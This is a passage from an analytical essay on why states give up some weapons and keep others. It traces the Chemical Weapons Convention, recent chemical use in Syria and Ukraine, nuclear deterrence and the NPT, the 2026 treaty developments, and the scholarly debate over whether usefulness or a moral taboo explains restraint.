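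Neither side in the Senate debate believed that inspectors would catch every violation, but supporters of the treaty argued that small violations wouldn't matter much in a war. In govinfo's record of the debate, one supporter quotes Richard Perle, an opponent of the treaty, who had testified that merely possessing lethal chemicals doesn't amount to a military capability. Shalikashvili conceded that a single ton of these chemicals could have a real political effect if terrorists used it against unprotected people.

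The chemical industry's main trade association supported the treaty despite the inspections it would bring. About 2,000 American plants would have to report on their work, nine-tenths of them on a simple two-page form. If the United States stayed out, its companies would face the trade restrictions that Bush had proposed for non-members, and Crowe cited an industry estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars in lost sales.

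The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. One of the Senate's conditions, according to the Arms Control Association, required a classified review of how to respond to a chemical attack without a chemical arsenal. Russia ratified the treaty that November.

The supporters' testimony needs some caution because they were trying to win a vote, years after the government had made its decision, and had good reason to say the country was giving up nothing. Royse faced the same difficulty with the expanding bullet. But the opponents had as much reason to name a battle that American gas could win, and they mostly argued about deterrence and cheating instead.

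The military also fought to keep tear gas, which it did find useful. Schlesinger told the Senate that the Joint Chiefs had pressed Bush to exempt it from the ban for purposes such as controlling crowds and rescuing downed pilots. The final treaty prohibited tear gas as a method of warfare but allowed it for police work. The United States also stayed out of the 1997 landmine treaty. Devereaux finds that many other military powers have likewise destroyed their chemical weapons but won't give up mines or cluster munitions.

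### Destroying the stockpiles

Members had until 2007 to destroy their chemical weapons and could ask for up to five more years. In 1994 Shalikashvili doubted that Russia could destroy its 40,000 tons in ten years but said the United States could easily destroy its own, Deseret News reported. Both countries missed even the extended deadline. Russia declared on 27 September 2017 that it had destroyed its stockpile, and the United States followed on 7 July 2023, 26 years after the treaty took effect.

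The delays don't seem to show that either government wanted its old weapons back. Both also closed or converted the factories, so rebuilding an arsenal on a useful scale would take a long time. Devereaux considers this the best evidence that they expect never to need one.

Some chemical weapons may remain even though all *declared* stockpiles have been destroyed. Britain concluded that Russian agents had used a military nerve agent in an attempted assassination in Salisbury in 2018. But an assassin needs only a tiny amount, while an army would need thousands of tons and units trained to use it. A state can therefore give up chemical weapons for war and still find them useful for assassination, although the treaty forbids both uses.

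### Who still uses chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a nerve agent killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It handed over its declared stockpile, but chemical attacks continued, many of them with chlorine. OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to blame the Syrian air force for several, including one that killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018.

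Devereaux attributes Syria's use of gas to the weakness of the government's other forces. The fighting in Aleppo lasted four years, while American, Iraqi and British troops cleared the smaller city of Fallujah in less than two months in 2004. The Syrian government was short of soldiers and modern bombs, so the alternative to gas was often a barrel filled with explosives and scrap metal. Its opponents and the civilians around them had no protection against gas. Gas was useful to Syria because it lacked better weapons, just as old shore guns would be useful to a country with no missiles.

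Ukraine is a harder case, because Russia has a large modern arsenal. The US State Department said on 1 May 2024 that Russian forces had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and had also used tear gas as a weapon. It thought they were probably trying to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of fortified positions. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence agencies said Russia was using such chemicals more and more. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of chemical attacks.

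In three reports between November 2024 and June 2025, the OPCW confirmed that samples Ukraine had collected near the front contained CS, a common tear gas. Its experts weren't asked to decide who had used it. The evidence for chloropicrin comes mainly from the intelligence agencies.

If these accounts are right, the gas helps because it forces soldiers out of shelter and into the open, where drones and artillery can hit them. American troops had found the same thing in Vietnam, according to the National Security Council summary of 1969, which says that using tear gas together with lethal weapons had made it easier to kill the enemy with fewer American casualties. Devereaux's comparison of a ton of gas with a ton of explosive misses this effect, because here the gas makes explosives more effective instead of replacing them.

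| War | Chemicals and user | Target | What the chemicals added | Could the target reply in kind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Tear gas, United States | Enemy fighters under cover | Made other weapons more effective | No |
| Iran–Iraq | Lethal gas, Iraq | Massed infantry; Kurdish civilians | Stopped attacks, opened ground | Not at first |
| Syria | Nerve agent and chlorine, the government | Besieged rebels and civilians | Terror, where better weapons were scarce | No |
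| Ukraine | Tear gas and reportedly chloropicrin, Russia | Soldiers in trenches | Made other weapons more effective | Not without breaking the treaty |

Lethal gas has helped weaker armies more than leading ones. For tear gas, the kind of fighting seems to matter more than the strength of the army, since the United States used it in the 1960s despite being a strong military power. An army that can't get past a dug-in enemy may want gas even if it has plenty of modern weapons.

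The targets in all the table's cases also couldn't easily retaliate with chemical weapons. That might explain the cases as well as Devereaux's distinction between modern and static armies does, and four wars are too few to separate the two explanations. The first explanation would also suggest that Spring had a point about deterrence, at least for countries without strong conventional forces.

Tear gas is also the chemical the Convention controls least. Members had to destroy their lethal chemical weapons, but all of them may keep tear gas for their police, so an army that wants to use it in a trench war doesn't have to rebuild a banned industry first.

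## Why have the nuclear powers kept their nuclear weapons?

Admiral Crowe told the Senate that the American military would give up nothing under the chemical ban. But in October 1986, when he was chairman of the Joint Chiefs, he had warned President Ronald Reagan that abolishing ballistic missiles within ten years would put national security at high risk. Those missiles carry many of the country's nuclear warheads. The usefulness explanation predicts this difference between his views on chemical and nuclear disarmament if nuclear weapons do something that nothing else in the arsenal can.

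### What nuclear weapons add

Nuclear weapons destroy their targets quickly and predictably. Planners can calculate accurately what a warhead will do even to a hardened military target, as Panofsky points out, whereas a commander who uses gas or germs has to guess at the enemy's masks and vaccines. An attacker can also deliver nuclear weapons in many ways, and getting around a defence almost always costs much less than building it. A nuclear-armed state can therefore threaten an enemy with a definite and enormous loss within hours, even if it is losing the war on the ground. By contrast, Nixon's science adviser thought in 1969 that biological retaliation might take a month.

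The threat of retaliation works only if enough weapons would survive a surprise attack. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, recalled that the United States took about two decades to achieve this. It replaced exposed bombers and missiles with missiles spread so far apart that one enemy warhead could destroy only one, and it put others on submarines. Once both superpowers could retaliate after any attack, neither could expect to gain by striking first.

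Governments want nuclear weapons to deter both nuclear attacks and conventional attacks that could defeat them. In the earlier inequality, *H* > *B* + *pL*, deterring nuclear attack adds nothing to *B*, the weapon's added value. If nuclear weapons served only to deter nuclear attack, good enough inspections could make abolition acceptable. Panofsky wanted this to be their only purpose, but in 1998 he found that only China, of the five recognised nuclear powers, had adopted that policy.

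Deterring invasion does add to *B*, especially for a state with weaker conventional forces. NATO relied on nuclear weapons in the Cold War because it thought the Soviet army was stronger than its own. Russia adopted much the same policy in the 1990s, after its army had declined. In *Weapons of Mass Destruction, Strategic Deterrence, and Great Power Competition*, Bernstein, Anderson and colleagues (2020) describe nuclear weapons as one of the few strategic technologies in which Russia can still compete with the United States. They think China wants a force that can survive an American attack, so that it could resist nuclear threats and press its advantage in a regional war. The think tank Defense Priorities says North Korea's small arsenal has also deterred the United States.

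Nuclear weapons don't prevent every attack on the states that have them. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region in 2024. All three attacks had limited aims. No enemy has tried to conquer the homeland of a nuclear-armed state, although conquest has been rare since 1945 even among states without nuclear weapons.

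### Why the last weapons are the hardest to give up

The nuclear powers have already given up most of their warheads. The world total peaked at about 60,000 during the Cold War and is now a little over 12,000. The superpowers could give up so many because a country that can already destroy every important target in Russia gains almost nothing from another thousand warheads. Each remaining warhead is worth more as the arsenal shrinks, and the last few dozen provide most of the deterrence.

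The loss from undetected cheating, *L*, also rises sharply as arsenals approach zero. If two rivals each have 1,500 warheads and one secretly keeps ten more than a treaty allows, the extra ten hardly matter. But if both have promised to keep none, the same ten give the cheat a nuclear monopoly.

The chance of missing a violation, *p*, is also hard to reduce. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published a history of its plutonium production in which the records and the measured stocks differed by 2.8 tonnes, enough for hundreds of weapons. Decades of imprecise measurement and waste probably explain the difference, but a foreign inspector couldn't be sure. Schelling remarked that his freezer could hold enough plutonium for a bomb. He thought any "responsible" government would hide some material, if only because it had to assume others would.

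Even honest disarmament would leave scientists, laboratories and plans in place. Schelling expected the former nuclear powers to prepare for rapid rearmament and to track one another's facilities so that each could attack the others' first. In a crisis they would race to rebuild, and the winner might use its first few bombs to stop the others from rebuilding or to demand their surrender. He pointed out that there were no nuclear weapons in 1939, yet the United States invented, built and used them before the Second World War ended.

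Schelling's argument is weaker than it looks because it compares a disarmed world in crisis with an armed world that is not in crisis. Rebuilding weapons would take at least days or weeks, while a missile launched on a false warning can't be recalled. The ability to rebuild might also deter cheating, as Jonathan Schell had proposed in *The Abolition* (1984), since any state that rearmed would expect its rivals to do the same. Schelling considered this possibility too. His main complaint was that advocates of abolition hadn't studied such crises nearly as carefully as strategists had studied deterrence.

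### Two attempts at abolition

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, about nine of them. That month the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for abolition to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every mine and factory that could contribute to a bomb, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator from punishment. The United States would get rid of its own bombs only after this system was working.

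Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. A treaty would ban the weapons and require their destruction within three months, and governments would work out controls separately. Baruch's timetable would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the Americans stayed armed, and Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

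The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan couldn't work without Soviet consent. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, so even a fairer timetable might not have persuaded him. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Forty years later, the two superpowers came closer to agreement. In January 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev proposed that all countries give up nuclear weapons by 2000. When he met Reagan in Reykjavik, Iceland, that October, they discussed eliminating ballistic missiles or all long-range nuclear weapons within ten years. On the second day, Reagan said he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev answered that they could do it.

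Gorbachev's one condition was that for ten years the United States test its Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile defence based partly in space, only in the laboratory. Reagan refused. He saw the system as insurance against hidden missiles, which would have lowered *L* for the United States. But it raised *L* for the Soviet Union, because an American government that cheated would have both secret weapons and a missile defence. Reagan offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev didn't believe him, replying that the Americans wouldn't even share milking machines.

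The leaders had gone much further than their own generals and allies. Crowe's warning came two weeks later. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was alarmed because Western Europe depended on American nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet armies. Britain, France and China hadn't agreed to anything. The dispute over missile defence stopped the deal in Reykjavik, but even a signed agreement would have met opposition from people who thought the weapons were irreplaceable.

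In 2007 Kissinger, who had advised Nixon to give up biological weapons, joined three other former American officials in calling for a world without nuclear weapons. By then the United States had the strongest conventional forces and might have gained from such a world. Russia needed nuclear weapons most, so it had the most to lose, and it could prevent a ban, just as the state that most needed submarines could in 1921.

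### The bargain of 1968

The nuclear powers wouldn't give up their own weapons, but they could try to stop other countries from getting them. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Panofsky calls nuclear weapons the "great equalizer" because they narrow the gap between weak and strong countries, which gave the strong ones a reason to stop their spread. The Soviet Union also badly wanted to keep West Germany from getting them. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of what became the NPT.

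The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five recognised nuclear powers keep *B*, the benefit of their own weapons, while reducing *H*, the harm they expected from other countries' weapons. In return, they offered civilian nuclear assistance and promised to negotiate disarmament, with no deadline.

The other members had reasons to accept such an unequal treaty. Most had no prospect of building a bomb, so they gave up little. They also benefited from one another's promises, because the NPT binds them all equally. A country that doesn't trust its neighbour may prefer that neither has the bomb, even if five distant powers do.

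Countries that could have built nuclear weapons needed more persuading. West Germany and Japan had American protection, which gave them much of the security that their own arsenals would have provided. Sweden had studied building a bomb for years before concluding that having one might attract a Soviet attack. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea, which depended on American troops, to drop its weapons plans. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also ran for only 25 years at first, after which members could reconsider.

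India, facing a nuclear-armed China without a reliable protector, called the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory and stayed out. Israel and Pakistan, which also had dangerous neighbours and no formal nuclear guarantee, stayed out too. The countries that refused non-nuclear status were mostly those that would have gained the most from a bomb, as the usefulness explanation predicts.

### Nuclear threats in place of gas and germs

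The United States had renounced biological and chemical weapons, so it could no longer threaten to answer a biological or chemical attack in kind. Panofsky saw only two substitutes, superior conventional forces or a nuclear threat. American officials refused to say publicly which they would rely on. In March 1996 William Perry, the defense secretary, told the Senate committee considering the chemical ban that the response to a chemical attack would be "absolutely overwhelming" and "devastating", without saying which weapons he meant. Supporters of the ban could therefore argue that the country would still be protected without chemical weapons of its own.

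Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, objected to this policy, which officials called "calculated ambiguity". His main argument is that it creates a "commitment trap". If a president hints at nuclear retaliation and the enemy uses gas anyway, the president may feel obliged to carry out the threat to be believed next time. This pressure makes the threat credible, but it also makes nuclear war more likely if deterrence fails.

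Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that without a nuclear threat there is a 10% chance of a chemical attack, and a 1% chance that the president would answer it with nuclear weapons. The overall chance of nuclear use is then 0.1%. Now suppose that a threat cuts the chance of an attack to 4% but raises the chance of nuclear retaliation to 30%. The overall chance of nuclear use rises to 1.2%, twelve times as high, even though a chemical attack is less likely. Sagan also feared that a frightened enemy might use its chemical or biological weapons by accident, without authorisation or after a false alarm.

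The French analyst Bruno Tertrais replied, in a passage quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, that a deliberately vague threat commits no one to a particular response, so it can't trap anyone. He also couldn't believe that a president would use nuclear weapons to protect a reputation.

The 1991 Gulf War gives both Sagan and Tertrais some support. President George H. W. Bush had privately rejected nuclear retaliation even for a chemical or biological attack, as he and his adviser Brent Scowcroft later wrote. Vague public warnings hadn't committed him to anything, which fits Tertrais's view. But Iraq didn't use gas in the war, so Bush's decision was never tested. Sagan adds that publishing the secret also did harm, because future officials may think they need more explicit threats to avoid seeming to bluff again. In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), Sagan still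 wanted to replace calculated ambiguity.

Nuclear threats may also weaken the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which keeps other countries from getting nuclear weapons. In 1995 the nuclear powers renewed their promises, with exceptions, not to use nuclear weapons against NPT members that have none. George Bunn, a lawyer whom Sagan quotes, asked how weaker countries nearer the danger could be persuaded to do without nuclear weapons if the country with the strongest conventional forces needed them against gas. Panofsky thought the United States didn't need them against gas, and warned that such threats raise the status of chemical and biological weapons to that of a poor country's nuclear arsenal.

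The bans on chemical and biological weapons, which apply equally to every member, seem to rest partly on the unequal nuclear treaty. Nuclear weapons gave the great powers a fallback if a rival cheated, so abolishing them could make biological weapons attractive again, as Admiral Vannoy argued in 1969. But about 180 of the BWC's 189 members have no nuclear weapons, and many of them have no nuclear-armed ally either. Those without either joined without that fallback, probably because most had never wanted biological weapons.

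The NPT's unequal rules can also keep states from joining the bans that apply to everyone. Egypt, for example, has refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention while Israel remains outside the NPT. For a government in Egypt's position, a rival's nuclear arsenal is a reason to keep the chemical option open.

### States that gave nuclear weapons up

Four states have given up nuclear weapons they built or inherited, which seems to count against the claim that states give up only weapons they can spare.

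| State | What it had | What it received | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Six bombs of its own | An end to much of its isolation; access to civilian nuclear trade | No foreign attack |
| Ukraine | About 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads, plus shorter-range ones | Reactor fuel, debt relief, American money and security assurances | Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022 |
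| Kazakhstan | About 1,400 long-range Soviet warheads | American money and security assurances | No foreign attack |
| Belarus | 81 Soviet long-range missiles | American money and security assurances | Russia announced in 2023 that it was stationing nuclear weapons there |

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. Its white-minority government had feared attack by Soviet-backed forces, especially the Cuban troops in Angola, and planned to reveal the bombs in an emergency to make Western governments intervene. By 1990 the threat from those forces had largely gone, because the Cubans were leaving and the Cold War was ending. President F. W. de Klerk, who was starting to dismantle apartheid, had the bombs destroyed, took South Africa into the NPT in 1991 and revealed the programme in 1993. Some observers suspect that he also didn't want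 to leave the weapons to a Black-majority government.

The three former Soviet republics had weapons on their soil but not full control of them, because Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine might eventually have bypassed the codes, but it would also have needed an expensive industry to maintain the warheads, and its economy was collapsing. Russia and the United States insisted that it disarm. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders, but the memorandum didn't oblige anyone to defend them.

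Ukraine is the hardest of the four cases for the usefulness claim because it had good reason to fear Russia. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that it should keep a nuclear deterrent for that reason. A working arsenal might have prevented the later invasions, or an attempt to build one might have brought a Russian attack much sooner. Ukraine gave up the chance of a future deterrent rather than one it could already use, so the case is weak evidence against the claim. Even so, Ukraine's experience will probably make other governments less willing to take the same risk.

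None of the four gave up its weapons under an equal ban. They joined the NPT's lower tier while five other members kept theirs.

### Is the usefulness exaggerated?

The cases so far show that governments believe nuclear weapons are useful, but several scholars think this belief is wrong. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), the political scientist John Mueller argued that the superpowers would have avoided a third world war even without nuclear weapons, because both had won the second, were fairly satisfied with the result, and knew how destructive another would be. A nuclear war would be worse than a conventional one, but he thought the prospect of either was enough to deter them.

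Robert Jervis answered Mueller the same year. Leaders who start conventional wars often expect a quick and easy victory, as Germany did in 1914 and again in 1940, when it had some success. Jervis thought nuclear weapons made that hope much harder to sustain, because each side could destroy the other within hours, even after losing on the battlefield. Mueller's argument works best if leaders correctly judge in advance how destructive a war will be, and some leaders in both world wars plainly didn't.

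In *The Winning Weapon?* (2007), Ward Wilson questioned whether the bombing of Hiroshima, which gave nuclear weapons their reputation, had forced Japan to surrender. American bombers had already attacked more than sixty Japanese cities in the summer of 1945, and some of those raids did damage comparable to Hiroshima's. Japan's top leaders didn't meet to discuss surrender until 9 August, three days after Hiroshima but only hours after the Soviet Union invaded Japanese-held Manchuria. Wilson concluded that the invasion mattered most, because it ended Japan's hope of Soviet mediation and opened a second front.

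Other historians, including Sadao Asada, still consider the bomb decisive. It gave the leaders who wanted peace a way to surrender without blaming the army, and the emperor mentioned it in his surrender broadcast. Even if Wilson is right about Japan, his argument is mainly about coercion. Japan was already at war and had to decide whether to stop, while a government that hasn't started a war has an easier choice, since it can avoid the danger by doing nothing.

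Benoît Pelopidas called reliance on nuclear weapons "a bet portrayed as a certainty" in the title of his chapter on their added deterrent value in Goodby and Shultz's *The War That Must Never Be Fought*. Government planning papers can show that officials trusted deterrence, but not whether the enemy would have attacked without it.

Supporters of the TPNW stress the danger of deterrence failing. At the treaty's first review conference, its president, Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, said it "defies credibility" that states could keep nuclear weapons forever without their ever being used. The arithmetic supports him if the yearly risk stays constant, since a 1% chance of nuclear war each year becomes 63% over a century, and a 0.1% chance becomes almost 10%. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) also quotes Melissa Parke, the head of the leading campaign for the ban, who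 rejected the idea that anyone could manage such weapons responsibly.

A deterrence theorist can reply that a disarmed world would also carry a yearly risk from conventional wars between great powers and from a race to rearm. The two sides disagree about which risk is larger and how many deaths to expect in each case, and nobody has good data for either estimate. Schelling relied on more than sixty years without nuclear use, which he credited partly to deterrence and partly to a taboo against the weapons. But that record can't rule out a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, because even at that risk the chance of sixty years without one is more than half.

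### The treaties in 2026

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the main limits for another year without verification, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports. The United States never formally replied. The two countries now have no binding limits on these weapons for the first time since 1972.

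Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports why New START is difficult to replace. The United States wants a treaty that covers Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China says the United States and Russia must cut first because their arsenals are larger. Russia said it would keep to New START's limits for as long as the United States did.

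American planners are also looking for more uses for nuclear weapons. New Pentagon guidance will put more emphasis on shorter-range weapons and limited nuclear strikes in regional wars, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, said he wanted to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options". The guidance may also put less emphasis on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces, which has been one of the main reasons for large arsenals. The United States could therefore rely more on nuclear weapons but need fewer of the largest ones.

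The NPT's members met in New York in the spring of 2026 and failed to agree on a final document, for the third review conference in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces much of the deadlock to one sentence, which said that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it. Iran, which belongs to the treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, objected. It also wanted the document to condemn attacks on its internationally safeguarded nuclear sites by the United States and Israel, which both have nuclear weapons. Other members were also worried that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement.

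On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, discussed nuclear weapons during an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the weapons' spread to other countries, but announced no negotiations on cutting their own arsenals, an omission that the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) criticizes.

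The TPNW conference ended on 4 December with a declaration and nine decisions, all adopted by consensus. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that members agreed to set up an international system to help victims of nuclear use and testing but postponed a trust fund to pay for it. The Arms Control Association's statement to the conference, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), credited the treaty with strengthening the norm against nuclear weapons but said it hadn't put enough pressure on the states that have them. Nearly all the treaty's members had already promised under the NPT never to acquire nuclear weapons, so they gave up very little by joining.

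## Is it usefulness or moral rejection that decides?

Supporters of the TPNW hope that condemning nuclear weapons will eventually make them harder to keep, even though no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty. They are relying on a *taboo*, a shared moral rejection of a weapon that restrains states whether or not the weapon would give them an advantage. Some scholars think a taboo explains the ban on gas better than usefulness does. If so, Royse's rule may reverse cause and effect, because armies could have neglected gas as a result of its condemnation.

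### Why gas and not flamethrowers?

The political scientist Richard Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, rejects three common explanations of why states avoid gas: that people naturally dread it more than other weapons, that states fear retaliation, and that armies find it useless. Soldiers who had lived through gas attacks disagreed about how bad they were, and in 1926 the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, declared gas "one of the most humane weapons of warfare". Fear of retaliation can't explain why, in many wars, states with chemical weapons didn't use them against enemies that had none. Experts disagreed for decades about whether gas was useful. During the Second World War, the American general Alden Waitt called it the most promising weapon against Japanese soldiers in caves.

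Price's own explanation begins in 1899, when governments at The Hague banned shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas. Because of that ban, critics in the First World War could condemn any use of gas, even against soldiers, whereas they condemned most other weapons only for particular uses, such as attacks on civilians. Diplomats built on the ban in 1925. Civilians also experienced so little gas warfare that they never got used to it, as they did to bombing.

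Later restraint also strengthened the taboo, whatever the reason for that restraint. In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995), Price describes a Senate hearing on Iraq at which someone remarked that gas must be reprehensible because even Hitler hadn't used it, though nobody in the room knew why he hadn't.

This history is a better explanation than usefulness for why governments singled out gas and left flamethrowers alone. But the taboo also owed something to the low usefulness of gas. Price says the 1899 ban was easy to agree on because nobody had the weapon yet or thought it very important. The American delegate, Alfred Mahan, still refused to support it, arguing that nobody could prove an undeveloped weapon inhumane. Many of the states that later fought without gas had other ways to win, so not needing gas explains their restraint as well as a taboo does.

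### A taboo on using nuclear weapons, but not on owning them

The nuclear taboo is narrower. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) defines it as a moral belief that no state should use nuclear weapons first. The taboo doesn't stop states from owning them or preparing to use them.

American leaders in the 1950s expected nuclear weapons to become accepted. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, predicted in 1956 that this would happen as soon as people could get hold of them. The United States resisted the taboo on nuclear weapons for years because it wanted to rely on them for its security. Tannenwald gives much of the credit for the taboo to antinuclear campaigners, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons. The stalemate between the superpowers also helped, but only from the 1960s, after the taboo had begun to form. In an earlier article, *The Nuclear Taboo*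 (1999), Tannenwald called deterrence a wrong or incomplete explanation of why nobody had used the weapons since 1945.

If Tannenwald is right, weaker states and protesters can restrict even the most powerful weapon, which Royse's rule doesn't predict. But a rule against first use restricts a nuclear power much less than it restricts an army that wants to fight with gas. Nuclear weapons can deter a nuclear attack without anyone firing them, and the taboo still allows the threat of retaliation. Gas is of little use in battle to an army that may never use it first. The taboo is more restrictive for states that threaten first use to deter an invasion. NATO relied on that threat in the Cold War and never renounced first use. The Soviet Union renounced it in 1982, but Russia dropped the pledge in 1993, when its conventional forces were much weaker.

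### Why armies held back in the Second World War

All the main powers in the Second World War had gas, but only Japan used it on the battlefield, in China. Before the war, governments had also tried to restrict submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians, but only the restraint on gas held. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro explains that restraint mainly by military culture, meaning an armed service's settled beliefs about how to fight. In his account, armies had built their plans and training around other weapons and were badly prepared for chemical war.

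Germany fits this explanation fairly well. Legro (2000) found that the German army and its chemists had no qualms about gas, but when the war began many of the newest agents weren't available in a form troops could use. A shortage of raw materials and quick victories with conventional weapons then made gas a lower priority. The same evidence could also support Royse's argument, since an army that is winning with tanks and aircraft has little need for gas. The taboo may have had some influence too. Price cites a postwar study that partly attributed the low priority of gas in German spending to international law.

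Germany was losing by June 1944, so its early victories and its habits no longer explain as well why it didn't use gas. The historian Barton Bernstein, in American Heritage's *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985), quotes an American army expert who thought German gas could have delayed the Normandy landings by six months. Gas would probably have given Germany a real military advantage at that point. Fear of retaliation is the best explanation for Germany's restraint, since Churchill had publicly threatened in 1942 to gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union.

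Churchill wanted to use gas after German flying bombs hit Britain that summer. He told his military advisers that it was "absurd to consider morality on this topic" and asked for a cold-blooded calculation. They objected on grounds of usefulness and deterrence: gas would take aircraft away from more effective bombing, probably wouldn't decide the war, and would bring German retaliation. Churchill grumbled that he couldn't fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time", and gave way.

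President Roosevelt had stronger moral objections. In June 1943 he promised that the United States would never use gas unless its enemies used it first. That December, after heavy losses in the battle for the island of Tarawa, General William Porter of the Chemical Warfare Service asked the army to use gas against Japan. The army refused because Germany might then use it in Europe. The navy and the air force didn't want to use gas either. Admiral Ernest King, the navy's chief, thought high explosive was at least as effective "hit for hit and pound for pound".

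### Marshall's proposal to gas Japanese troops

Germany's surrender on 8 May 1945 removed the main danger of retaliation. Japan had made only about 7,500 tons of chemical agents, compared with 135,000 in the United States, and it lacked the air power to use them against American troops outside its home islands. On 29 May General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, proposed using gas on the last pockets of Japanese resistance. He told Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that it needn't be the newest or most potent kind, because the aim was to sicken the defenders until they stopped fighting. Marshall considered gas no less humane than phosphorus or flamethrowers.

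General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, also wanted to use gas. Time magazine reported that military thinkers agreed gas would save Allied lives if troops used it against caves. Army planners expected only limited Japanese retaliation, mainly against civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea, and thought they could persuade the American public to accept using gas. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, replied that Roosevelt had ruled out being the first to use it. A year earlier Leahy had told Roosevelt that gas and germ warfare would violate "every Christian ethic I have ever heard of".

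Historians disagree about what happened next. Bernstein writes that Marshall apparently never took the plan to President Truman. Richard Frank, in the National WWII Museum's *The Horribles*, says Marshall asked Truman in May and that Truman refused, citing Roosevelt's policy. A memorandum of the 29 May conversation is collected in Burr (2005), *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, but that conversation was with Marshall, not Truman.

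If Frank is right, this is the war's best evidence for the taboo, because a president refused a weapon that his leading general expected to save American lives, when the enemy could do little to retaliate. Bernstein's version is weaker evidence, because the plan could have been dropped for lack of interest from the navy and air force. But he too thinks the loss of American prestige from breaking Roosevelt's public promise would have outweighed the benefit of using gas.

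Marshall did not call gas indispensable in either version, and the war ended before the invasion in which it might have mattered most. In late 1943, about three-quarters of Americans opposed using gas first, but by mid-1945 close to 40% supported it. Bernstein suspects that heavy casualties in Japan might have changed Truman's mind.

That August the United States dropped atomic bombs on two cities. Truman later described the atomic bomb as "far worse than gas or biological warfare" because it killed civilians wholesale. So cruelty alone doesn't explain which weapons American leaders avoided. They had a rule against gas but none yet against the bomb, as Price's account would lead us to expect.

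### Did stigma make gas useless?

Armies improve most weapons through use and practice. Price thinks the taboo kept them from improving gas this way. If a government expects never to use a weapon, it will spend less on developing it, give its best officers other jobs and rarely practise with it. The weapon then performs badly, and generals report truthfully that they do not need it. A historian who reads only their reports will conclude that the government banned the weapon because it was useless.

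Suppose, with invented numbers, that two weapons start out equally useful, at 10 units each, but people condemn one of them. An army then improves the accepted weapon by 5% a year and the condemned one by 1%. After forty years, the accepted weapon's usefulness is about 70 units and the condemned one's is about 15. The army can then easily give up the condemned weapon, but only because condemnation slowed its improvement.

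There is some evidence that this happened to gas. In the mid-1930s the US Chemical Warfare Service had about 500 army personnel and $1.5 million a year. Nixon's renunciation of toxins also ended work on them before anyone knew how useful they could be. A taboo can lower a weapon's added value by encouraging alternatives, too. Tannenwald counts the build-up of conventional forces to replace battlefield nuclear weapons as one sign that the nuclear taboo has affected policy.

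But neglect can't be the whole explanation. In 1942 the Chemical Warfare Service received a billion dollars and had more than 60,000 employees, although some of the money paid for firebombs and flamethrowers. Both superpowers then spent much of the Cold War building chemical arsenals. Neglect also doesn't explain some of the weapons' weaknesses. More money might not have made biological weapons fast enough for retaliation, and masks and suits protect a modern army from gas whether or not there is a taboo.

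The nuclear taboo hasn't had the same effect on investment. Governments have spent heavily on nuclear weapons since the 1950s because they are useful even if nobody fires them. Stigma seems to reduce investment in a weapon mainly when governments already doubt its value. Low usefulness can therefore make a weapon easy to condemn, and condemnation can then make it even less useful.

### Three rules that came early

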